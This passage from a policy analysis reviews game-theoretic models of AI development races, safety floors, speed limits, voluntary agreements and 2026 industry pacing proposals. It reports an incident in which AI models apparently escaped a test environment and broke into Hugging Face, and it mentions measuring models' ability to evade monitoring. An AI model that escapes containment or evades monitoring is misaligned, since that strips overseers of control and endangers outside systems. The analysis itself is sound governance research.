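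Capital requirements also differ from most safety floors proposed for AI. They change how much a bank's owners stand to lose but let the bank choose its investments, whereas a testing floor tells developers what work to do without changing what they stand to lose. A closer equivalent of the banking rule would require developers to put up money that they would forfeit after a serious accident. This would still be a weak deterrent against a disaster large enough to destroy the company anyway.

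### A floor under only part of the supply chain

In the race model, the floor helps because it limits what a rival can do. If the other firm is a partner, the same assurance about its behaviour can make a company less careful. Laufer and colleagues modelled a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer first brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can then add more. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two firms share. Each firm's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

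In a simple case, revenue equals the final level of safety and each firm takes half. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5 and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875. Suppose the law requires only the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the general developer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to reach the minimum alone. Safety falls to 0.49. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's drops to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business.

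A weaker floor reduces safety more. The general developer gains from this strategy whenever the floor is between 0.375 and 0.5, so a floor of 0.38 would lower safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that in the simple version of their model, some weak floor always lowers safety, however the firms split the revenue, unless one firm takes all of it.

Floors on both firms give a much better result. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must deliver 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms could not have reached this outcome by a private promise, because once the general developer had reached 0.5, the specialist could stop at 0.75 and make 0.3125, leaving the general developer with 0.125. Knowing this, the general developer would not invest unless the law bound the specialist too.

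Laufer and colleagues also ran nearly 50,000 simulated games in which the firms chose performance as well as safety. Safety again fell when the floor was slightly below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist. Both firms gained when the regulator placed roughly equal demands on them.

The model has only one general developer, so it cannot show what happens when several race. It is relevant to proposals to regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying AI models. If a hospital or bank must guarantee a safe product, its supplier has a reason to do less safety work, and a specialist may be unable to add some kinds of safety later at a reasonable cost.

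### When enforcement goes too far

A floor can also be too strict. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues tried to identify when a race needs regulation at all. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best move.

In the model, developers advance in steps towards a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but if it is unsafe throughout, it has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

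When the prize is large and close, two comparisons determine what happens.

1. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, and they get it s times as fast if they avoid a disaster. Safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when p is greater than 1 − 1/s.
2. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, being safe is worth a quarter of the prize on average, and being unsafe is worth 0.75s(1 − p) of it. Safety spreads by imitation only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

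If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, the developers are better off taking the risk. Above 78 percent, the danger makes them careful even without a law. In between, they would do better if they were all safe, but they end up unsafe, and this is where Han and colleagues see a need for regulation.

Adding competitors widens that middle range. With N teams, the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. It rises to 94 percent with five teams and about 98 percent with ten, while the lower threshold stays the same. A larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins. More rivals therefore make enforcement necessary in cases where two developers would have restrained themselves.

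When the prize is a long way off, income from each round matters more than winning, and developers may be more cautious than is good for them as a group. Han and colleagues would have regulators encourage risk-taking in that case.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added penalties to the model. A safe developer could slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of its own speed. Strong penalties reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range even when they slowed the punisher as much as the offender. But when they slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, they also suppressed risk-taking below the lower threshold, where it would have benefited the group. Rewards for safe developers avoided this problem, though they usually reduced unsafe behaviour less in the middle range. The paper suggests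 rewards while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions if it is clearly dangerous from the start, as with new aircraft and medical products.

A regulator might avoid the dilemma by punishing only developers that break a promise to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compared this with punishing every unsafe developer, which is closer to what a safety floor does. Punishing every unsafe developer again discouraged useful risk-taking when the danger was low. Punishing only those that broke a promise avoided this and improved safety in the middle range. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) presents punishing only promise-breakers as better than punishing every unsafe developer or punishing nobody.

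The promise works because developers that refuse to make it gain no head start. They face no penalty, but the developers that were willing to promise abandon their own precautions when competing against them. This threat is reasonable if an accident costs a company its profits, but poor if an accident could kill many people, because carrying it out makes two developers reckless instead of one.

All of these models let every developer compete equally with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed developers in networks where a few have many competitors and most have only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common, and the need for regulation shrank. Networks in which everyone had the same number of competitors made almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could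 influence a whole industry by focusing on a few of its members. The number of developers may therefore be a poor guide to how hard they race.

The warnings about over-regulation depend on how these models count harm. In a disaster, the unsafe developer loses its winnings, and in some versions the other competitors lose too, but nobody outside the race is harmed. This is why a 30 percent chance of disaster can be acceptable in the 2019 model. If a disaster also caused outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, the risk above which society prefers safe development would fall from 33 percent to about 3 percent. A floor that looked excessive when only the developers were considered would then be justified over most of the range.

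## Speed and total risk under a minimum standard

A minimum standard for safety work does not limit how fast developers advance or how many there are. Faster progress or more developers can make a disaster more likely even if every developer obeys the law.

In most race models, a team can go faster only by being less safe, so these models cannot show how a safety floor affects speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab divides its computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research, and a third use, serving customers. A lab can therefore do more safety research and still speed up by using less computing power to serve customers.

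### When a lab will accept a delay

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, it is dangerous both to use a capable model and to train a stronger one with unknown properties. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A slower lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level.

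A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's future earnings. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals tied with each other wins it 55 percent of the time.

Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly rates of catastrophe. A total hazard of 0.12 means about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. Suppose one of three labs considers taking a month longer. With Gan's numbers, the delay lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because its earnings arrive later, and by another 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. The delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, but the lab can reduce only the danger from its own models, which is a third of the industry's.

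If a month's delay by all three labs would cut the industry's hazard by 0.06, a month's delay by one lab cuts it by 0.02. That is worth about 2 percent of the lab's payoff, less than the 2.75 percent it would lose, so the lab refuses. It accepts only if a delay by everyone would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month in Gan's terms. For N labs, the condition is

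V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here V is how much the hazard would fall if every lab took one more month, and r is the monthly discount rate. In the contest, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

The threshold for a worthwhile delay is 5.0 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. A month's delay reduces each lab's payoff by 2.5 to 2.8 percent in all three cases, but the share of the hazard that each lab controls falls from a half with two labs to a quarter with four. Under a speed rule that binds every lab, no lab falls behind by waiting, and the hazard from all of them falls. A month's delay is then worthwhile even if it removes only 0.25 percent of the hazard.

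| Setting | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a speed rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In these figures, the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so adding a lab changes only the incentives. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, the threshold peaks at three labs and then declines slightly, and labs may slow down when a fourth arrives. Total risk still rose with each added lab in all the cases Gan calculated, with up to five labs.

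### More safety work at the same race

Every lab in these examples uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety. In the test that comes closest to a safety floor, Gan forced all three racing labs to use 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 53.6 percent. The labs also raised the share they used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which left none for customers.

With research held at 50 percent, Gan's equations give a risk of about 46 percent. The extra safety work would have removed 29 percentage points of risk, but the faster race cancelled about 8 of them. Most of the remaining risk comes from the speed at which the labs were already moving, which the floor did not reduce.

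A speed rule combined with the same 25 percent safety share lowers the risk to 4.1 percent. The speed rule accounts for nearly all of the reduction, since the risk is 5.8 percent under the rule even when labs spend only 5 percent on safety. But the rule almost stops capability research and stretches the takeoff period to nearly six years. If the rule may delay labs by at most a year, the risk is 47 percent, not far below the risk with the floor alone. The speed rule's large advantage in this model therefore depends on a government's willingness to wait for years.

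A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a speed rule that binds all three labs. When a single lab adopted the rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk fell to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the binding rule achieves.

Gan found one other way to slow the labs, which is for each to publish every advance in capability immediately. None could then get ahead, and each lab's research would raise a danger that all of them shared, so they would choose the same slow pace as under the speed rule, however many labs there were. Real publication would fall short of this, because labs would delay it or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read the results. Disclosure floors are very different from this arrangement, since they mostly make safety plans and incidents public, not advances in capability.

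### Why the figures are only illustrative

Gan describes the calibration as a scenario, not an estimate. The 75 percent risk and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, not evidence that real labs are racing this hard.

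Gan also recalculated the results with a 25 percent risk at full speed. A racing lab then accepts a month's delay if it removes 1.7 percent of the hazard, compared with 8.3 percent in the main case. A speed rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. The contest for the prize also matters less. Removing it first closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and the speed rule, down from 91 percent. Removing it after making each lab count all the danger it creates closes another 20 percent of the gap, down from 39 percent.

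In the model, labs do not choose the assumed pace when the risk is below about 12 percent, however strong the contest is. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher because the model assumes a fast takeoff.

Gan's model also leaves income from customers out of the labs' payoffs, so labs lose nothing by taking computing power away from customers to keep racing. Real developers need that income to pay for their chips. A law that made them spend more on safety might force them to cut back on capability research too, and a floor would then slow the race more than the model implies.

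### Total risk with more developers

Even if a floor kept every developer equally careful and speed did not change, each new developer would add another chance of disaster. If k projects each have a probability p of causing one, and the chances are independent, total risk is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1 percent, this gives the earlier figures of 3 percent for three projects and 9.6 percent for ten, so a fixed standard protects society less as the number of developers grows. To keep the total risk at 3 percent with ten projects, a regulator would have to limit each project's risk to about 0.3 percent, which is more than three times as strict.

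The k in this formula counts chances for a disaster, which can outnumber the companies. Three developers that each train four dangerous models a year create 12 chances. If the chances are independent and each carries a 1 percent risk, total risk is 11.4 percent a year. Training models twice as often would raise it to about 21 percent, even if no new developers entered and each model were trained just as carefully.

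Failures may not be independent, however. At the extreme, the only risk could come from one hidden flaw that all developers share. If that flaw had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, total risk would be 1 percent with either three developers or ten. Polborn's model is similar because every player faces the same unknown danger threshold. A mix of shared and separate flaws seems more likely. Suppose about half of each developer's 1 percent risk comes from a flaw common to all and half from its own mistakes. Total risk is then 2.0 percent with three developers and 5.4 percent with ten, so extra developers still add risk, but more slowly than if their failures were independent.

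There is some evidence that safety failures at different developers have common causes. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A uniform testing floor could make failures more correlated, because every developer would prepare for the same tests and might miss the same dangers. Total risk would then depend less on the number of developers, but it could still be high if the shared tests missed something serious.

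The number of projects also matters less if only the winner's safety counts. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, one team builds an AI and the others stop. If a floor limits each team's risk to 1 percent, total risk is also limited to 1 percent, whether there are three teams or ten. This model would fit frontier AI if the first success ended the danger from all the other developers. But a developer can cause harm before it finishes a model, or without ever releasing it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

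Another careful developer could also make the others less dangerous. Amodei argues that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. If so, the formula overstates the danger of adding a developer whose models help with defence, because it omits that help. Nobody has measured how large the benefit would be.

### The 2026 proposals to pace development

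Calls for a speed rule came from inside the industry in 2026. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan notes that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The statement's supporters wanted the option to slow down later, with a neutral body verifying that every company followed the same rules.

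According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledged that competition prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Gan's result for a single cautious lab supports this claim, though even that lab achieved something. How far rivals could limit their own speed without a law is a separate question.

Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown now. One reason was the Hugging Face break-in. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors, and which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Amodei's plan had three steps:

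1. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Pacing would not mean halting training. Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have been of little use because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. With current models to study, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

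*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss alongside the November proposal for a common limit. The figures show how quickly the industry could reach such a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear as loss moves from about 0.70 to 0.68. Crossing that range would have taken 11 months at the earlier rate, but takes less than seven weeks at the current one.

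Anthropic is speeding up too. An independent analysis found the company developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

### Problems with measuring speed

Pretraining loss is an imperfect quantity for a speed rule to limit because it reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers and successful actions, which can make it much more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability.

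Kaplan considered loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper. A limit on loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning, so it would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137, before the more capable o3. Developers could also change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

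Comparing companies is harder still. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) observed that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's. Each piece is then easier to predict, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to any limit than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared dataset.

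Larsen and colleagues worry more about gaming of the limit and about an "overhang", a stock of better training methods that companies have discovered but are not yet allowed to use. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, these methods could allow very rapid progress. Someone could also steal them. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, because an overhang is a net harm only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. They would prefer to restrict research on training methods as well.

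Besides loss, Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how a company allocates its computing power. A regulator would need to know this allocation to enforce a speed rule like the one in Gan's model, which caps the share that goes to capability research.

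### Objections to the pacing proposals

Some critics think the companies' offers are too small. In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before a new frontier model could help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the proposed wait was 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop. Häggström assumed, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 12 weeks, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, closer to the year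 or two Amodei hoped to gain. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Others object to who is making the offer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This objection applies most strongly to a limit that the companies design and less to one that a government sets and enforces, though a common limit could still favor the leader by keeping companies in their current order.

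People who might otherwise agree worry about the economic and international consequences. Axios reported that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that American companies and officials feared slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

### Whether a release standard would act as a speed rule

A release standard could slow development without any explicit limit on speed. If a more capable model has to pass harder tests, and the safety work needed to pass them takes time, developers cannot release new models faster than they can make them safe. How much this slows development depends on what developers are allowed to do with a model before it passes.

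Suppose a developer can train a stronger model every three months, but the standard requires six months of safety work on each, and the developer can do this work on only one model at a time. If the law restricts only release, the developer will have trained eight models after two years and released three. Its internal research moves as fast as before, and it can use the unreleased models to help build their successors. If the law also forbids using a model to develop the next one until it passes, and the developer needs each model to build the next, the law slows development too, because each generation takes nine months instead of three. After two years, the developer will have trained three models and released two.

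Gan's calibration includes a rough estimate, from the AI Futures Project, of what such a standard could do. In the group's worked example, independent assessors estimate the risk each company poses, and the government caps it. The group judged that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan modeled this as a 12-month pause in capability research while safety research continued. Because the 40 percent is a judgment that went into the model, the model does not test whether the standard would work, but it shows how a cap on risk can operate through delay.

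Under Pachocki's proposal for a common limit, every company would wait for the same milestone. A release standard instead lets each company proceed as soon as its own model passes, so the first to pass gains a head start. That could encourage companies to compete at safety research, but it also gives them a reason to rush the tests or press for lenient ones. A lead of a few weeks may be more valuable when more rivals are close behind.

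## Voluntary agreements among many rivals and what law adds

Frontier developers could promise one another to meet a common minimum of safety work or to keep to a common limit on development speed. If such promises held as well among ten companies as among two, there would be less need for a law. Economists have long studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high but are all tempted to undercut one another.

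### How numbers strain a promise

The standard tool for analyzing voluntary agreements is the repeated game, in which the same firms face the same choice every year and can respond to what the others did. Suppose an industry gains 60 a year from restraint, split equally among its firms. A firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole 60 for one year. The others then abandon the agreement permanently, and no firm gains anything from it again.

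Whether a firm keeps its promise depends on δ (delta), the value it puts today on receiving 1 next year. If δ is 0.8, an income that starts now and never ends is worth five times its yearly amount. Two firms get 30 a year each, which is worth 150, so neither would give it up for 60. Six firms get 10 each, which is worth only 50, so every one of them would rather break the agreement. With n firms, the agreement holds only if

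δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Firms | Yearly share | Value of keeping the agreement (δ = 0.8) | Value of breaking it | δ needed | δ needed if a breach stays hidden for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 30 | 150 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Six | 10 | 50 | 60 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Ten | 6 | 30 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column is higher because a firm that escapes notice for two years takes 60 twice.

Voluntary agreements are hardest to sustain when firms think the race is nearly over, because δ also depends on how likely they think the contest is to continue. If a firm discounts a year's delay by 5 percent and sees a 10 percent chance that a breakthrough will end the contest within the year, δ is about 0.855, which is high enough to sustain an agreement among six firms but not seven. If the chance is 30 percent, δ falls to 0.665, which is too low for even three.

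The formula assumes that a firm that breaks the promise can take all of its rivals' business. If it could only double its own share, δ would have to be 0.5 whether there were two firms or ten. In this model, adding rivals weakens a promise because it leaves more business for a firm to take by breaking it, so the effect is largest where one company can quickly win most of the market.

Laboratory experiments support the general pattern. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler had participants play firms that chose how much to produce. Pairs sometimes held back output and raised their joint profits. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms with no agreement, and groups of four or five never held back. But these players could not talk to each other. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Fonseca and Normann let players communicate.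 Profits rose whatever the number of firms, and they rose most in medium-sized industries. AI executives can talk too, so experiments without communication probably understate what they could agree on. Both experiments were about output or prices, though, and no player risked a shared disaster.

### Two firms that restrain themselves

The risk of a shared disaster can change the result. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between a complete pause and a full race. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, slower than a racing firm. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

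The following numbers are invented, but the thresholds come from the model. Safety knowledge advances at half the speed at which a firm can develop AI. Developing at full speed raises a firm's profits at a rate of 60 percent a year, and a rival developing at full speed reduces them by 40 percent a year. If both firms race, profits grow by 20 percent a year. If both develop only as fast as safety knowledge advances, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by 10 percent a year. For simplicity, the annual rate of disaster is the same however far the firms have moved ahead of safety knowledge.

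- Below a rate of 10 percent a year, the danger costs the firms less than the growth they would give up by pacing. No promise to pace permanently can hold.
- Between 10 and 30 percent, both outcomes are stable. Each firm paces if it expects the other to, and races if it expects a race.
- Above 30 percent, a race between the two is no longer stable. A firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

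In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing with a simple threat. Both keep to the pace of safety, and if either departs from it, both race from then on. With a disaster rate of 20 percent and a discount rate of 25 percent, pacing is worth 6.7 times a firm's current yearly profit, while racing is worth 4 times. A firm still cannot get the better outcome by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that paced until its rival caught up, and then had to race anyway, earned about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Gan's lone cautious lab reduced the danger, but that does not compensate a firm for lower profits.

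Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety knowledge advances at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the thresholds fall from 10 and 30 percent to 5 and 15 percent, because the firms then give up less growth by pacing.

This is good evidence that rivalry does not always prevent restraint, but a risk that is "low" for the firms may be very high for everyone else. At a disaster rate of 5 percent a year, two racing firms have a 39 percent chance of causing a disaster within ten years, and pacing is still not in their interest. The firms count only their lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society.

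Secrecy makes restraint harder. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys an AI system, some time after building it, so a firm that secretly speeds up can gain a lead before the other responds. With the same invented numbers and a disaster rate of 12 percent, the firms can keep pacing with a delay of up to about eight months. At 15 percent, they can do so with a delay of 20 months, because they have more to lose. Racing is still possible however short the delay.

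Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within each company could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models. This part of their analysis assumes that only deployed models are dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in showed that unreleased models can be dangerous too, so these figures may understate the harm of secrecy.

### Beyond two firms

Less is known about larger groups, but an earlier model by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), has one result that covers them. In the model, development is dangerous, and a firm that stops can never start again. If every firm immediately sees when another stops, then all of them stop by a certain point, however many there are. The last firm still developing would prefer to stop at that point, so the second-to-last knows that if it stops, the last will too, and the same reasoning extends back to the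 first. The stopping point can still be later than a single firm without rivals would choose.

The result depends on trust and on how quickly each firm can detect that the other has stopped. If detection is too slow, there are outcomes in which neither of two firms ever stops, and disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a "crazy type" that will never stop. Faster detection can do harm at first, since a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see.

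Fudenberg and Koh analysed trust only between two firms, but a firm's confidence that all its rivals will stop is likely to fall as their number grows. Suppose a firm gives each rival an independent 90 percent chance of stopping if the others do. Its estimate of the chance that all will stop is then 90 percent with one rival, 59 percent with five and 39 percent with nine.

The pacing thresholds are the same for ten firms as for two if the extra rivals only divide up the existing competition, so that together they reduce a firm's profits as much as one rival did before. This extension of the model assumes that every firm sees the others' progress immediately. In that case, adding firms undermines pacing mainly by making it harder for them to detect each other's progress and trust each other, and a regulator might be able to improve both detection and trust.

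### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two American industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with different results. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main US chemical trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution and safety that every member had to adopt. For its first decade or so, the programme had no compulsory outside inspections and no explicit penalties.

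King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong, and members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Other differences between members and non-members could have affected their results. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, compared more closely matched plants and also found that members' plants polluted more, by about 16 percent after weighting emissions by toxicity.

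The same two economists found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. This may be why the programme reduced accidents but failed to reduce pollution. If so, voluntary commitments on AI, like the market incentives in Tsoy's model, may do little to prevent disasters that mostly hurt people outside the company.

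Nuclear operators went further. Months after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant. The grades are not public, but INPO has shared them with the industry's assembled chief executives, and the operators' insurer has considered them when setting premiums.

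In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) credited INPO with large improvements but found that it relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to act, and senior executives left.

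Dozens of companies took part in INPO, so self-regulation can work among many companies. But most of them were regional monopolies that could not take each other's customers, and another serious accident anywhere might have closed all their plants. Frontier developers can take each other's customers, though they share some of the risk that an accident at one would hurt them all. The regulator is only one of several differences between the two industries, so comparing them cannot show how much it contributed to INPO's success. The events at Peach Bottom are more direct evidence, because the same criticism had little effect before the regulator acted and a large effect afterwards.

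### What AI companies have promised

Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined later. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public, so these scores are better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security, but a rival deciding whether to trust the others can't tell which it is.

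Companies made more specific promises in the next round, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI among them. The British technology secretary at the time said that, in the extreme case, the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

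The number of signatories later grew to 20. By the end of 2025, METR, which evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded those 12 policies against standards from other high-risk industries and gave them between 8 and 35 percent. Few companies had such policies before 2023, so the commitments did change behaviour, but they were less effective at making the policies strict.

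Some of these policies also let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival proceeds without similar ones. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed this if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. The company would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, promising to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

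Such clauses make sense for each company on its own, and they could deter a breach, as the threat to race does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they also tie every company's safeguards to those of the least careful developer, and the more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to trigger the clause.

Companies can also rewrite a promise that has become burdensome. Anthropic's original policy committed it not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 the company dropped this as a unilateral commitment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such promises made little sense for one company while competitors were pressing ahead. The new version kept a more limited promise to delay development, which depends partly on Anthropic being in the lead. Kaplan's explanation is about as direct an admission of the racing effect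 as a company is likely to make, although companies have an interest in blaming rivals for decisions that also benefit them.

### The White House Accord

The most recent promise has the US president behind it. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

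1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

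The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Accord leaves room to turn the measures into law later, but it creates no new regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

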